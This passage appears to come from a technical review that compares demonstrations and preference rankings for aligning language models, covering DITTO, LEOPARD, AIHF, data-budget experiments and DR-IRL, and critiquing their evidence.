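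$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] = J(\pi^*) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The condition is that the right-hand side exceeds the demonstrations' average reward. By this identity, that just means the model beats the demonstrations, so a developer can't use the result to predict when this will happen.

#### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

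Shaikh and colleagues also compared DITTO with collected preferences. One member of the team wrote four demonstrations and judged 500 pairs of responses. When the pairs came from the original Mistral model, DPO on all 500 brought no improvement relative to DITTO. When they came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, DPO did better, but it would still have needed more than 500 pairs to match DITTO.

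This is probably because the original model never wrote anything like this person's emails, so choosing between its samples couldn't reveal the style. The result is plausible for a personal style, and the method would save a lot of time. Writing four demonstrations would be faster than judging 500 pairs unless each demonstration took more than 125 times as long as each comparison.

But the test involved one person, who had helped to design DITTO, and each win rate was based on only 20 pairs. With so few pairs, a true win rate of 50% could easily be measured as anything from 30% to 70%. The experiment held the annotator and the starting model constant, but not the amount of data or the time spent. Testing style also favours demonstrations, because the aim is to resemble them.

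### LEOPARD

DITTO derives its ranking from the history of training, while LEOPARD, introduced in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025), uses whatever feedback people can give. LEOPARD fits one reward to preferences, positive demonstrations and negative demonstrations (examples of what not to do).

LEOPARD treats all the feedback as partial orders, which rank some pairs and leave others unranked. Positive demonstrations rank above everything the trained agent does, and the agent's behaviour ranks above negative demonstrations. If people have also ranked the demonstrations among themselves, LEOPARD includes those rankings. Each preference between two samples is its own partial order, so contradictory preferences can't create a cycle within one order.

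The probability of an order is then the product of the probabilities of a series of choices, in which each item is chosen over everything below it. The formula for each choice is the one in GraphDPO's loss, except that the implicit reward is replaced by a separately learned reward, multiplied by a constant for how consistently the feedback follows that reward. Suppose E is a positive demonstration, an expert supplies B as a negative one, and a judge prefers A to the bare answer C. LEOPARD then trains the reward to rank E above the other three, A and C above B, and A above C, so one judgement and two demonstrations give a complete order.

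Brown and colleagues prove that if the loss falls below $\log 2$, the reward agrees with every comparison in the feedback. If the reward doesn't score an item above one ranked below it, that item has a probability of at most one half, which alone adds at least $\log 2$ to the loss. But the loss is a sum over items, so with 1,000 items the average loss per item would have to be below 0.0007, which is impossible if any preferences contradict each other.

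The assumption that all the agent's behaviour is better than the negative demonstrations can also fail. In Cliffwalking, a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff, the agent's own attempts could easily be as bad as the negative demonstrations. Brown and colleagues therefore ranked both below the positive demonstrations but did not rank them against each other. The same approach would be sensible for a language model that often writes answers like B.

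LEOPARD was tested in several reinforcement-learning environments with known rewards, including Cliffwalking, with 16 runs per setting. It outperformed both the usual method of learning a reward from demonstrations and then refining it on preferences, and an adversarial method that uses both kinds of data. Combining kinds of feedback often worked better than devoting the whole feedback budget to one.

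This evidence has little direct bearing on text. The agents were not language models, and no people gave feedback. A program generated the preferences from the true reward using the Bradley–Terry formula, so the simulated judges behaved exactly as LEOPARD assumes. The demonstrations came from an agent trained on that same reward. Human experts and judges may want different things, which would make it harder to fit one reward to both.

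### Training on both at once or in sequence

The standard pipeline already combines the two kinds of data by running SFT first and preference training second. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, argue that this wastes information, because the reward model never learns from the demonstrations. Their method, AIHF (alignment with integrated human feedback), fits the reward to both:

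$$\max_\theta\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model that maximises the RLHF objective for the reward $r_\theta$. The first term is the two-level problem that Li, Li and colleagues used to learn a reward from demonstrations alone. The second is the ordinary reward-model objective, and $w$ sets the balance. With $w = 0$, AIHF becomes RLHF.

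Training alternates between two steps. The first uses reinforcement learning to improve the language model under the current reward. The second updates the reward so that demonstrations score higher relative to the model's latest samples, and preferred responses score higher relative to unpreferred ones.

#### Multiplying and averaging

Li, Zeng and colleagues work out what each approach converges to when there are only a few possible responses. Training in sequence adds the two rewards, which multiplies the odds from the two datasets. Joint training averages the two distributions, giving more weight to the larger dataset. The table shows how often each trained model would give the first of two possible answers when 80 of 100 demonstrations give it.

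| Comparisons | Demonstrations alone | Preferences alone | In sequence | Jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first answer wins 1 of 4 | 80% | 25% | 57% | 78% |
| The first answer wins 75 of 100 | 80% | 75% | 92% | 78% |

In the first row, training in sequence lets four comparisons undo much of what 100 demonstrations had established. Li, Zeng and colleagues mean cases like this when they say that joint training is more robust to unbalanced data. A developer could also protect against this loss by raising $\beta$ in the second stage.

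The second row is less favourable to AIHF. Both datasets favour the first answer, and training in sequence gives it a higher probability than either dataset does, while joint training stays between the two. If the first answer really is better, the 92% from training in sequence is the better outcome. Averaging reduces noise, but in this simple case it also prevents the model from going beyond its data, and going beyond the data is one of the main reasons for using preferences.

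#### AIHF against the standard pipeline

In their smaller experiment, Li, Zeng and colleagues used 10,000 preferred responses from HH-RLHF as demonstrations and the rest of the dataset for preferences and prompts. They trained Pythia models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and scored the results with a separate reward model. Averaged over three runs, AIHF ended with a higher score than RLHF from each of two starting models. Its score was still higher when they varied the ratio of demonstrations to preferences, and it stayed closer to the starting model than RLHF did.

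Both methods used the same data, so this tests joint training against training in sequence, not demonstrations against rankings. The demonstrations were also responses that had already won a comparison, so the experts and the judges agreed by construction. AIHF might have more trouble with data from people who disagree.

The larger experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, 208,000 UltraChat demonstrations and about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. AIHF beat the other methods, including zephyr-7b-beta, on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Li, Zeng and colleagues call zephyr-7b-beta the RLHF model, but Hugging Face trained it with DPO, so it differs from the AIHF model in training algorithm as well as in the order of the stages.

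Two simpler versions of AIHF combine demonstrations and rankings without a separate reward model. One adds the SFT loss on demonstrations to the DPO loss on ranked pairs, and the other adds SPIN's loss to DPO's. Both beat zephyr-7b-beta, but they kept training on demonstrations throughout, so part of the gain could come from that extra training rather than from the combination.

Li, Zeng and colleagues tested AIHF's reward model on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. It scored higher than both a reward model trained on preferences alone and DPO's implicit reward, especially on reasoning. So demonstrations seem to contain information that helps a reward model rank other responses, at least when the model also trains on real rankings. The benchmark doesn't show whether the gain extends to responses of nearly equal quality.

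### Equal numbers and equal cost

None of these experiments shows whether a developer with a fixed budget should buy demonstrations or rankings. Raghavendra and colleagues come closest, with over 1,000 training runs on budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. They divided each budget in five ways, from demonstrations only to preference pairs only. Within each task, the demonstrations and preference pairs were either all human-made or all synthetic, and the two sets shared no prompts.

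When only one kind of data was used, demonstrations worked better than the same number of rankings. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters improved steadily with more SFT data. DPO without SFT helped only the larger models, and only with a lot of data.

At larger budgets, where a mixture did best, the proportion of demonstrations mattered. On summarisation, helpfulness and school mathematics, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. The first few demonstrations seem to help a great deal and later ones much less. Wiliński and colleagues' PARED, which also did well after SFT, fits this pattern. Mathematics was a partial exception, since even the best mixture there was only modestly better than SFT alone.

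Raghavendra and colleagues also replotted their mathematics and instruction-following results to see how the answer depends on price. The prices ranged from a demonstration costing ten times as much as a preference to a preference costing five times as much as a demonstration. Spending everything on demonstrations was best only when the budget was small or a demonstration cost much less than a preference. Otherwise, it was better to buy some demonstrations first and spend most of the remaining money on preferences.

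These comparisons match the starting model, the number of examples and, by recalculation, the cost, but they don't test the methods this report is mainly about. They used demonstrations for SFT rather than adversarial training, and took preference pairs from fixed datasets rather than from the trained model's own samples. Adversarial training might get more out of each demonstration, and fresh samples might get more out of each judgement. It is hard to say whether demonstrations or preferences would gain more.

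### Do single demonstrations outperform pairs?

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, ICLR 2026) makes a much stronger claim in its abstract, which states that recent research shows "single-response demonstrations can outperform pairwise preference data."

In the body of the paper, Cheng and colleagues credit this finding to Li, Li and colleagues' *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*. But that paper's main experiments compared ways of learning from demonstrations, none of which uses preference pairs. Its subtitle claims only that reward learning from demonstrations "improves SFT", which is a reasonable but different conclusion. Cheng and colleagues' claim would be better supported by Chen and colleagues' result that SPIN's average score overtook zephyr-7b-beta's, though the two models learned from different prompts and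 the cost of their data was not equal.

Cheng and colleagues' own experiments don't fill the gap. Their method, DR-IRL, starts from 1,000 harmful requests in each of seven categories. For each request, the language model itself writes a short chain of reasoning and a refusal, which serve as the demonstrations. DR-IRL learns a separate reward for each category, then trains the model with reinforcement learning, scaling the rewards by how hard each request seems.

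The table gives scores on StrongReject, a test of resistance to attempts to get harmful answers, where higher is better.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.505 | 0.503 |
| Reinforcement learning, preference-based training data | 0.811 | 0.516 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewards from demonstrations | 0.892 | 0.596 |
| DR-IRL (the same, with scaling by difficulty) | 0.936 | 0.880 |

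The second and third rows come closest to comparing the two kinds of data, and the rewards from demonstrations score about 0.08 higher on both models. But the baselines trained on a mixture of three general preference datasets covering helpfulness, safety and attempts to bypass safety training. The demonstrations dealt only with harmful requests, balanced across seven categories, and included reasoning. The third row also uses seven reward models. Although the starting models are the same, any of these differences could have raised a safety score. A fair test would have judges rank the model's responses to the same requests used in the demonstrations, and would give both methods the same budget.

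Cheng and colleagues also report that their reward models ranked pairs correctly 91.1% of the time, more often than two reward models they attribute to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each pair consisted of a prepared refusal and an ordinary reply from the language model, and the refusal always counted as correct. This accuracy shows how well the reward models recognise a demonstration, but not whether they could rank two of the language model's own refusals.
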